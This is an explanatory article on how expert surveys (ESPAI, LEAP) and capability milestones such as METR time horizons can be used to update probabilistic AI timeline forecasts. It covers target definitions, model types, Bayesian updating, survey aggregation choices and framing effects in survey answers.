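# Using expert surveys and capability milestones to update AI timeline forecasts

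## Timeline forecasts, independent models and the evidence that can change them

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a defined level of ability, such as outperforming people at every task. AI researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies all make such forecasts, and their central dates range from the late 2020s into the next century. Some forecasts come from an explicit model of AI progress, with inputs such as computing power and measured trends in AI capabilities, while others rely on the judgment of the forecaster or of surveyed experts. Both kinds go out of date quickly. Each time a new survey appears or an AI does something no AI has done before, forecasters have to decide whether to change their dates and by how much.

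### Reading a forecast as a curve

The most useful way to write a timeline forecast down is as a cumulative curve, which gives for every date the probability that AI reaches the target by then. The curve never falls. It also need not climb to 100%, because the target may never arrive. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
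|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 42% |
| 2031 | 9% | 51% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 67% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 82% |
| 2046–2065 | 10% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2029. The median, the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is late in 2031. The 10th percentile falls in the middle of 2028, and the 90th falls around 2061 if the last ten percentage points are spread evenly over their twenty years. This forecaster could therefore name 2029 as the likeliest year and still give a 70% chance that the target won't be reached by the end of it. The mean is undefined because the forecast puts 8% on "later or never".

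Published forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it. Part of the reason, as the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the model and the scenario *AI 2027*, explained to a reader, is that growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows later in the projection. If the present build-out does not lead to full automation, each remaining step takes longer.

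Few people give a full probability curve. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Some medians are also conditional. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 as the median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it does. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

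### Fixing the target

Two curves are comparable only if they describe the same event, so the forecaster's first task is to define that event. Six definitions are common. ESPAI uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly, has one definition of its own. The AI Futures Project uses Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

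| Target | What has to be true | What work counts |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All tasks; feasibility is enough |
| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | All occupations; feasibility is enough |
| LEAP's AGI | A system on the market outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Non-physical work; most LEAP panelists must agree that AGI exists |
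| AC | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding inside an AI company |
| SAR | AI can fully automate AI research, with judgment about what to try that matches the top human researcher's; roughly, a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI | AI research and development |
| TED-AI | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task | Cognitive work |

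A company could reach AC with an AI that still could not run a law practice. TED-AI could exist before any robot can wire a house, whereas HLMI, read literally, requires machines that can do such physical work too. If reaching one target entails reaching another, the probability curve for the harder target can never lie above the curve for the easier one. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is presumably good enough to replace a coding staff, so nobody should give TED-AI by 2030 a higher probability than AC by 2030.

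Adding a fixed number of years to a forecast for one milestone doesn't give a reliable forecast for the next. Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Project model gave a 30% chance that less than a year separates AC from superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), a 60% chance that less than three years do, and a 40% chance of a longer gap. The length of this gap is at least as uncertain as the date of AC, so a forecast that coding will be automated by mid-2030 is not enough to conclude that superintelligence will arrive in 2031.

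The labels HLMI and FAOL are a poor guide to what respondents are forecasting. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, HLMI meant a machine that does most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a much lower bar than every task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although ESPAI respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even respondents who read the wording carefully can give very different dates for very similar milestones. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

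Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that are still useful to separate: a capability's first existence, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment in widely used products; and its measurable effects on the economy or on security. Factories in the United States adopted electric power two to four decades before the gains appeared in productivity across the sector. Software spreads faster, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

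A forecast's target also includes the conditions it assumes. The HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, but the FAOL question does not. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If such a forecast gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030, a reader who accepts that forecast but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay arrival past 2030 would have an overall probability of 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

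### The main kinds of independent model

An independent model is a forecast built from inputs such as computing power and measured trends, without adopting other people's forecast dates. Forecasters have built them in four main ways.

The oldest approach estimates how much computing power the target requires and when someone will be able to afford it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, based a 1988 forecast of 2010 on the brain's operations per second, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. The most influential version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several biological estimates of the computation needed to train such a system, from what one brain performs in a lifetime to what evolution performed in producing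 brains. These ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra combined them into a weighted distribution, then estimated when enough computation would be affordable as algorithms improved, hardware got cheaper and budgets grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarized the result as a 10% chance by 2031 and a median of 2052. Two years later Cotra's own median was 2040, partly because Cotra had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind give central dates around 2030 when updated with newer trend data.

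Reference-class models ignore nearly all of that detail. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", also from the years before ChatGPT, treat AI research as a series of attempts that have so far failed. They start from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next attempt, after *n* failures and no success, is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956, when the field began, counts as one attempt, the 64 failures by 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. Davidson objected that the rule assumes a one-in-two chance of success in the first year, which nobody should have believed. If the first-year chance is one in a hundred instead, the yearly chance becomes 1/(*n* + 100), and the chance over the same sixteen years is about 9%. The result also depends on the start date and on whether an attempt is a calendar year or a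 year of one researcher's work. According to Epoch AI's summary, Davidson's model gave a 10% chance by 2044 and a median after 2100.

Trend extrapolation projects forward from what AI systems can already do or earn. The usual measure is the time horizon tracked by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The forecaster needs a current value, a doubling time and a threshold that stands for the target. The threshold is the hardest of these to justify. If the horizon is four hours and doubles every six months, it reaches a working month (160 hours) in about two years and eight months and a working year (2,000 hours) in four and a half years, but the trend doesn't show which of the two amounts to automating a job. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to AC, which is one reason it has since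 added trends in revenue and in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a team's work. In late 2025 the group noted that the leading AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but added that it is also unclear what revenue would count as AGI.

The fourth kind simulates AI research itself, including the help that AI gives to it. The AI Futures Project's model runs in three stages:

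1. AI automates coding. The model extends the time-horizon trend, bends it down for limits on chips, money and staff, and bends it up for the speed that AI adds to research. The stage ends at AC.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste already is when AC arrives and on how far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds the project back. The stage ends at SAR.
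3. AI improves itself without human researchers. If taste improves faster than new ideas become hard to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If not, the acceleration fizzles out and progress waits for more computing power.

The forecasters run the simulation many times with different parameter values, and the spread of outcomes is the forecast. Only some of the values are based on data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. The effect of relying on judgment was clear in December 2025, when a rebuilt version of the model put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than the April version had. Most of the shift came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, which the group said had changed their views more than new evidence from the same months.

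### Independent and all-things-considered forecasts

Forecasters who have seen a model's output shift by several years after a rewrite have good reason not to accept it outright. Their all-things-considered forecast is what they believe after also weighing other people's views and the model's possible errors. In December 2025, Lifland's simulation gave a median of late 2030 for AC, while Lifland's all-things-considered median was mid-2032. The 90th percentile was 2062 in the simulation and 2085 in Lifland's own forecast. Lifland gave two main reasons for the later dates. The simulation did not represent shortages of training data, and it might contain undiscovered mistakes. The second concern had a precedent. The group's previous model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when Lifland said 2030, and Lifland now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. In August 2026, Lifland's colleague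 Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% probability of AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

People report their own model's forecast separately from the forecast they reach after considering others' forecasts, because mixing the two makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Ana's model gives a median of 2030 and Ben's gives 2040. Ben sees Ana's forecast, averages it with 2040 and reports only 2035. If Ana then averages 2030 with 2035, the result is 2032.5, which gives Ana's model three quarters of the weight instead of the intended half. If Ben had also published the 2040 forecast, Ana could have used that instead. Separate reporting also lets readers see whether a revision came from new data, a change in the model or a change in the forecaster's judgment.

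In practice, models are not always independent of other forecasters' opinions or of their own results. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, set the doubling time for coding uplift at five months rather than the three and a half suggested by survey data from the AI company Anthropic, partly in deference to two other researchers. He deferred to them on a parameter rather than a date, but his model and their forecasts are still not fully independent. The group also disclosed that Lifland looked at the output of a simplified uplift model before choosing the inputs.

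Forecasts from explicit models and forecasts based on judgment can differ by decades. Epoch AI sorted the best-known forecasts of a few years ago into these two groups, and its weighted average had a median of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Epoch AI inferred that the judgments drew on information missing from all the models. That is probably right, but Epoch AI averaged the two groups with different formulas, which may explain some of the 44-year gap.

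### Bayes' rule and two kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the invented forecast above, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 was 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the forecaster then sees something that had a 60% chance of happening if the target is that close and a 30% chance if it is not. The ratio is 2, and the update is:

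3/7 × 2 = 6/7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 46%.

An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the forecast, however impressive it looks. Multiplying by the ratio is easy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in justifying it. Different parts of that justification are hard for surveys and for milestones.

A survey reports opinions about the target itself, so a forecaster doesn't need to argue that ESPAI respondents' dates for HLMI are relevant to HLMI. The forecaster does have to judge how the answers would have differed if HLMI were nearer or further off than they suggest. If researchers would have named much the same year in either case, because they have given the matter little thought or because the wording steered them, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is also close to 1 for a forecaster whose model already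 includes everything the respondents know.

On May 8, 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Despite possible measurement error, a milestone like this is an observation rather than an opinion, but forecasters still have to argue how it bears on a given target. That argument is fairly short for AC, because the benchmark consists of software tasks, but for HLMI it has to extend from software to every other kind of work, including physical work. The effect on a forecast also depends on the forecaster's model. A trend extrapolation or a simulation can take the new horizon as an input, while Davidson's reference-class model has no input for it and updates only on another year having passed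 without success.

Survey results also partly reflect milestones, because respondents follow the news. The 2023 ESPAI went out in the autumn, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and its 50% date for HLMI was thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's. A forecaster who had already shortened a timeline because of GPT-4, and then treated the whole thirteen-year shift as new evidence, would have counted GPT-4 twice.

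## What expert surveys ask and how to read their answers

The 2023 ESPAI's dates for a 50% chance of HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) depend on how the responses are analyzed. A later reanalysis of the same data, using different analytical choices, gave a single date of 2073 for both. A forecaster using the survey has to know which of these choices matter.

### Who answers ESPAI

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time with researchers who publish at top AI venues. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. The 2022 survey had 738, from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023, AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to researchers who had published at six venues, and 2,778 responded, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

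A paper at one of these venues shows that its author knows AI research, but not that they can forecast or that they know about the chip supply, company finances and regulation that also affect the date. Sampling by publication also misses people at AI companies who no longer publish, some of whom see new systems months before anyone else.

No respondent sees every question, because AI Impacts assigns many of them at random. The 2023 HLMI forecast uses 1,714 sets of answers, and the thousand or so respondents it leaves out may never have been shown the question. Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If two groups get different wordings of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference, since the groups are otherwise alike.

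Randomization can't correct for who agrees to take part, however, and only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 did. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary by the leader of AI Impacts, one reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risks, may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Their absence would affect the timeline results only if unconcerned researchers also expect slower progress, which seems likely but isn't certain. Sarma and colleagues raise a more direct concern, that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Either kind of selection would make the published dates too early.

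AI Impacts thinks critics underrate the survey. In its *FAQ*, written before the 2024 results were released, Katja Grace attributes this to misunderstandings of the method, and accepts that a terse write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed to them. The commenter who objected to the response rate also credited the team with taking steps to reduce non-response bias. Those steps make a large bias less likely, but nobody knows how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

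A forecaster can at least work out how much it might matter. Suppose respondents give HLMI by 2047 an average probability of 50%, and the people who did not respond would have given 40%. The average over everyone invited is then

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%.

The published curve climbs slowly after 2047 and doesn't reach 80% until 2110, so a shortfall of 8.5 percentage points could push the median back by about a decade. If non-respondents would have averaged 48%, the shortfall would be under two points and the median would hardly move.

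### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts asks about every milestone in two ways. Half the respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI has arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years wording, which asks for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Either way, each person gives three points on a cumulative probability curve. If researchers had a settled curve in mind, both wordings would produce the same curve.

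They trace quite different ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023 and found these medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
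| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2043 (20 years away) among respondents asked for a year and 2063 (40 years away) among those asked for a probability. The published date, 2047, combines the two groups' answers and is closer to the earlier one.

The same effect appears for single occupations. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. The first wording, which fixes the year, produces later dates than the second across the survey's milestones, as it did in earlier rounds of ESPAI.

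Answers also vary widely among people asked the same question. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

### From three points to a headline date

Three points are not yet a curve, and a forecaster who wants the probability for 2035 needs a value between them. The gamma distribution that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but in general not through three. AI Impacts picks the parameters that minimize the squared error

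Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the respondent gave for a date and *qᵢ* is the fitted curve's probability for the same date.

Adamczewski objects that this formula treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the scale. Five points matter little near the middle, but moving from 99% to 94% multiplies the chance of non-arrival by six. As a result, a gamma curve that can't fit all three points tends to fit two and miss the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of non-arrival from one in ten to one in 5,000. The fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers Adamczewski examined.

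There are two remedies. One is to keep the gamma curve and minimize the log loss instead,

−Σ [*pᵢ* log *qᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *qᵢ*)],

which penalizes false certainty heavily. The other is a more flexible family of curves that always passes through all three points. Adamczewski developed such a family, whose formulas are proprietary, and published the fitted curves so that others could check them. Neither remedy changes the aggregate much, because most of the original fits were acceptable. So the choice of curve matters to someone studying a particular respondent, and a forecaster who needs only the group result can ignore it.

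Combining the individual curves matters far more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski takes the median. Three invented researchers show how the two methods differ:

| By the end of | Ada | Bo | Cy | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 1% | 24% | 10% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 5% | 48% | 50% |
| 2080 | 99% | 90% | 15% | 68% | 90% |

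The mean and median nearly agree around 2050. In 2035 the mean is more than twice the median because Ada's high probability raises it, and in 2080 it is below the median because of Cy's doubt. Adamczewski found that the median also starts below the mean and later overtakes it for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations plotted, so the median gives a more concentrated forecast.

The mean and the median summarize the responses differently, and neither is simply correct. The mean gives every respondent's curve equal weight, as if adopting one at random, so it keeps the views of the minority who expect HLMI very soon. The median follows the middle of the group and doesn't change if the most extreme forecasts become more extreme. Adamczewski reports very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year gives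 the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

The alternatives have worse problems with these data. Averaging years doesn't work because a few respondents named such remote years that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. Statisticians often recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the arithmetic mean is about 5%. But many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the whole result 0% or 100%. An analyst can cap the extreme answers first, but the choice of cap then largely determines the result. For HLMI and FAOL, raising answers below 10% to 10% and lowering those above 90% to 90% makes the geometric mean of odds roughly match the ordinary mean.

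Adamczewski's preferred analysis makes one more change, which is to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The results compare as follows:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

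The published median for FAOL is 2116, not 2110. Including the FAOL answers accounts for almost all of the headline date's 26-year shift, from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied flexible curves and the median to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. The aggregation method mainly affects the ends of the curve. This matters a lot to anyone planning for an early arrival, because the 20% date for HLMI, 2031, depends on a minority of respondents who gave high near-term probabilities.

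Both analyses reduce a very wide range of opinion to one line. In the combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 anything from a 1% to a 60% chance, and automation by 2103 anything from 25% to 100%. Opinion on FAOL is polarized. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so the average describes few of them. The 95% band on AI Impacts' published plots shows how precisely the sample estimates the average, not how much respondents disagree. With well over a thousand answers, that estimate is quite precise. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire plot.

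### The 69 years between tasks and occupations

Respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, but on a literal reading it should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most very soon after. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

Sarma and colleagues report the gap but define HLMI much as Müller and Bostrom do. A long gap would be reasonable under that definition, because HLMI would be the easier target and so would come first. ESPAI's definition requires machines to be able to do every task, so the difference in dates can't be explained by HLMI being easier.

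Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. The two blocks also differ in that respondents forecast the automation of several particular occupations before they reach the FAOL question, which may bring the hard cases to mind. Neither difference looks big enough to justify the 69-year gap between the forecasts, leaving aside psychological explanations.

Most readers have heard only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at twenty works citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski argues for a combined figure because people will circulate a single headline number whatever analysts do, and writers given two separate numbers can choose the one they like.

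Adamczewski defends averaging across wordings by pointing out that AI Impacts already does it. The 2047 figure combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups, whose medians are twenty years apart. Anyone who objects that answers this sensitive to wording don't amount to an opinion about a date, and that averaging hides this, therefore has to give up 2047 too. This is a good defense, but it supports reporting a range at least as much as it supports 2073. Someone forecasting HLMI has no particular reason to think that the question about tasks drew out researchers' real beliefs and the one about occupations did not, so the FAOL answers are a reason to treat the HLMI date as uncertain by decades, mostly in the later direction.

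### Changes from one survey to the next

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, from 2164 to 2116. These changes are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because AI Impacts used nearly the same questions in both years. If a wording makes every date ten years too early, it does so in both surveys, and the error cancels when a forecaster subtracts one date from the other. The 13-year shift therefore isn't necessarily noise, even though it is smaller than the 20-year difference between the two wordings.

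Comparisons between successive surveys still have problems. The move from two venues to six changed the mix of respondents, so part of the shift in answers could reflect that change rather than people changing their minds. The fixed-years question also covers different calendar years each time. "Within 20 years" meant by 2042 in one survey and by 2043 in the next, so an exact comparison has to use the fitted curves.

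The 48-year shift for FAOL represents no more than about the same change in probability as the 13-year shift for HLMI, because the FAOL curve is much flatter. The FAOL curve gains 30 percentage points between 2051 and 2110, or about half a point a year, and flattens further after that, so 48 years correspond to at most 24 points. The HLMI curve gains 30 points in the 16 years before 2047, so 13 years correspond to about 24 points. Forecasters can compare surveys better by picking a year, such as 2040, and checking how the probability of reaching the milestone by then has changed.

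AI Impacts has since released results from the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, although its own list shows 2,778 respondents for 2023. A forecaster also needs to know how much sooner the dates became. AI Impacts planned to analyze later rounds of ESPAI with Adamczewski's code, which makes it easy to change the aggregation or to combine HLMI with FAOL. If a 2024 date calculated with either change were compared with the old 2047 date, the difference would mix a change of method with a change of opinion. A fair comparison applies the same analysis to both years' answers.

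The other limitation is the age of the answers. In October 2025 AI Impacts was still saying the 2024 results were coming soon. At the end of 2026 the answers are about two years old, so they are evidence of what researchers believed before seeing any of the systems released since.

### LEAP and its conditional dates

The Forecasting Research Institute built LEAP to be faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public expect of AI. The panel also includes policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. So "expert" covers a broader group in LEAP than in ESPAI, where it means a published AI researcher.

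LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their forecasts, which surveys of different people can't do. Analysts can also rule out a change in the sample as the cause of a change in results by comparing only people who answered both times. Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave of summer 2025. The question was how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than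 one.

In Wave 8, experts also forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

Writers are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. The multiplication that gives 40% by 2050 restores it for the other dates too:

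| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058.

These figures are approximate, because multiplying the group's medians is not the same as multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 80%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the products of each panelist's answers are 76%, 16% and 25%, and their median is 25%. Anyone with access to the individual answers should multiply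 each person's answers before taking the median.

The institute's post also gives two different definitions of AGI. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of quality. Before applying LEAP's dates to a particular target, a forecaster should check the question that panelists saw.

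Even on the lower bar, LEAP's result fits poorly with ESPAI's. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and may cost more than human labor, so it is a much easier target than HLMI and should be more likely by any given date. Yet LEAP's experts gave it roughly a 40% chance by 2050, while ESPAI's respondents, answering two and a half years earlier, gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Different samples may explain some of this, as may LEAP's requirement that most of the panel agree. ESPAI's forecast for FAOL is well after LEAP's for AGI, as logic requires. So whether LEAP's experts look more or less cautious than ESPAI's depends on which ESPAI question is used for the comparison.

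LEAP's own answers aren't fully consistent either. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to agriculture's, but their answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Some panelists may expect an impact that large from AI that falls short of AGI, or from AGI that most of the panel does not yet recognize. The comparison is also rough because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a product of medians.

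### When a question asks what other panelists will say

No official body will ever announce that AGI exists, so the institute requires panelists to agree in a later judgment, which it uses to settle the question and reward accurate forecasts. In LEAP's first wave, this approach led to a dispute over what one of the main results meant.

The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists will then say each one best matches what happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast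 to win 55% of the vote could have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

Two hypothetical panelists could both answer 23% for different reasons. One is sure that the picture in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid", so they consider a majority for "rapid" practically impossible. The other sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. The second panelist might instead answer 0% if they think the question asks for the most likely share rather than the average. The reported number equals a probability only if panelists expect near-unanimity and report an average, and the answers don't show whether they do.

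Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report speaking personally, defended the question. Murphy said that settling it by the panel's later judgment makes it possible to reward accuracy, and that the results can be read as probabilities that reality best matches a given scenario, provided the report says "best matches". The institute eventually went further and, by December 2, 2025, had revised both the report and the announcement, which now give the result as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Older summaries that quote a "23% chance" use the withdrawn wording, and forecasters should not use the figure as a probability in a calculation.

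Bouchard also objected that the scenarios included no option for near-stagnation. Even "slow" progress required AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. A scale that starts so high may pull answers upward. Murphy replied that people who expect less can still pick "slow" as the closest match, and that others had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. The software requirement soon stopped looking ambitious, since by May 2026 an AI was completing three-hour tasks with 80% success. Household robots are a better example for Bouchard, who noted that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus did not expect comparable ones until mid-2032. Measuring how much the scale affected the answers would require giving part of the panel a different version,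 as AI Impacts does with its two wordings. Murphy said that LEAP includes tests of this kind.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids confusing shares with probabilities because panelists directly give the probability that more than half the panel will agree. But agreement can come later than the event itself. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2050. Readers who want to know when the system will first exist should therefore treat LEAP's dates as somewhat late, by however long they expect the argument to last.

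## Why stated timelines can differ from what experts believe

Even when a survey question is well worded, the answer can be wrong in two ways. A researcher who privately expects HLMI around 2035 may answer 2050, which misreports the belief. Another may sincerely expect HLMI in 2050 and turn out to be wrong. A better question or more privacy might bring the first researcher's answer closer to 2035, but neither would correct the second researcher's mistake about AI.

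### Answers made up on the spot

The simplest reason a stated date can differ from an expert's belief is that the expert has no settled belief. Few AI researchers need a date for HLMI in their work, and those who first meet the question in a survey may spend only a minute or two on it. Answers formed that quickly should shift with small changes in the question. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 using ESPAI's two wordings. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability by a given year. At that rate, a group that puts HLMI 40 years away when asked for probabilities would put it about 17 years away when asked for years. In a model that also included respondents' personal characteristics, the wording was the only significant predictor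 of their dates.

Forecasts seem to depend less on the definition of the target than they should. For the researchers they first contacted in 2019, Zhang and colleagues lowered the HLMI threshold from every task to more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have an earlier date, but the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey, and the difference was not significant. Researchers could have come to expect slower progress, by just enough to offset the easier definition. It seems likelier that many of them answered a vaguer question about human-level AI, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL also suggests. The date was 42 years away in the 2016 survey and 41 years away in the 2019 one, which would fit a habit of saying "about forty years", although two surveys can't establish a habit.

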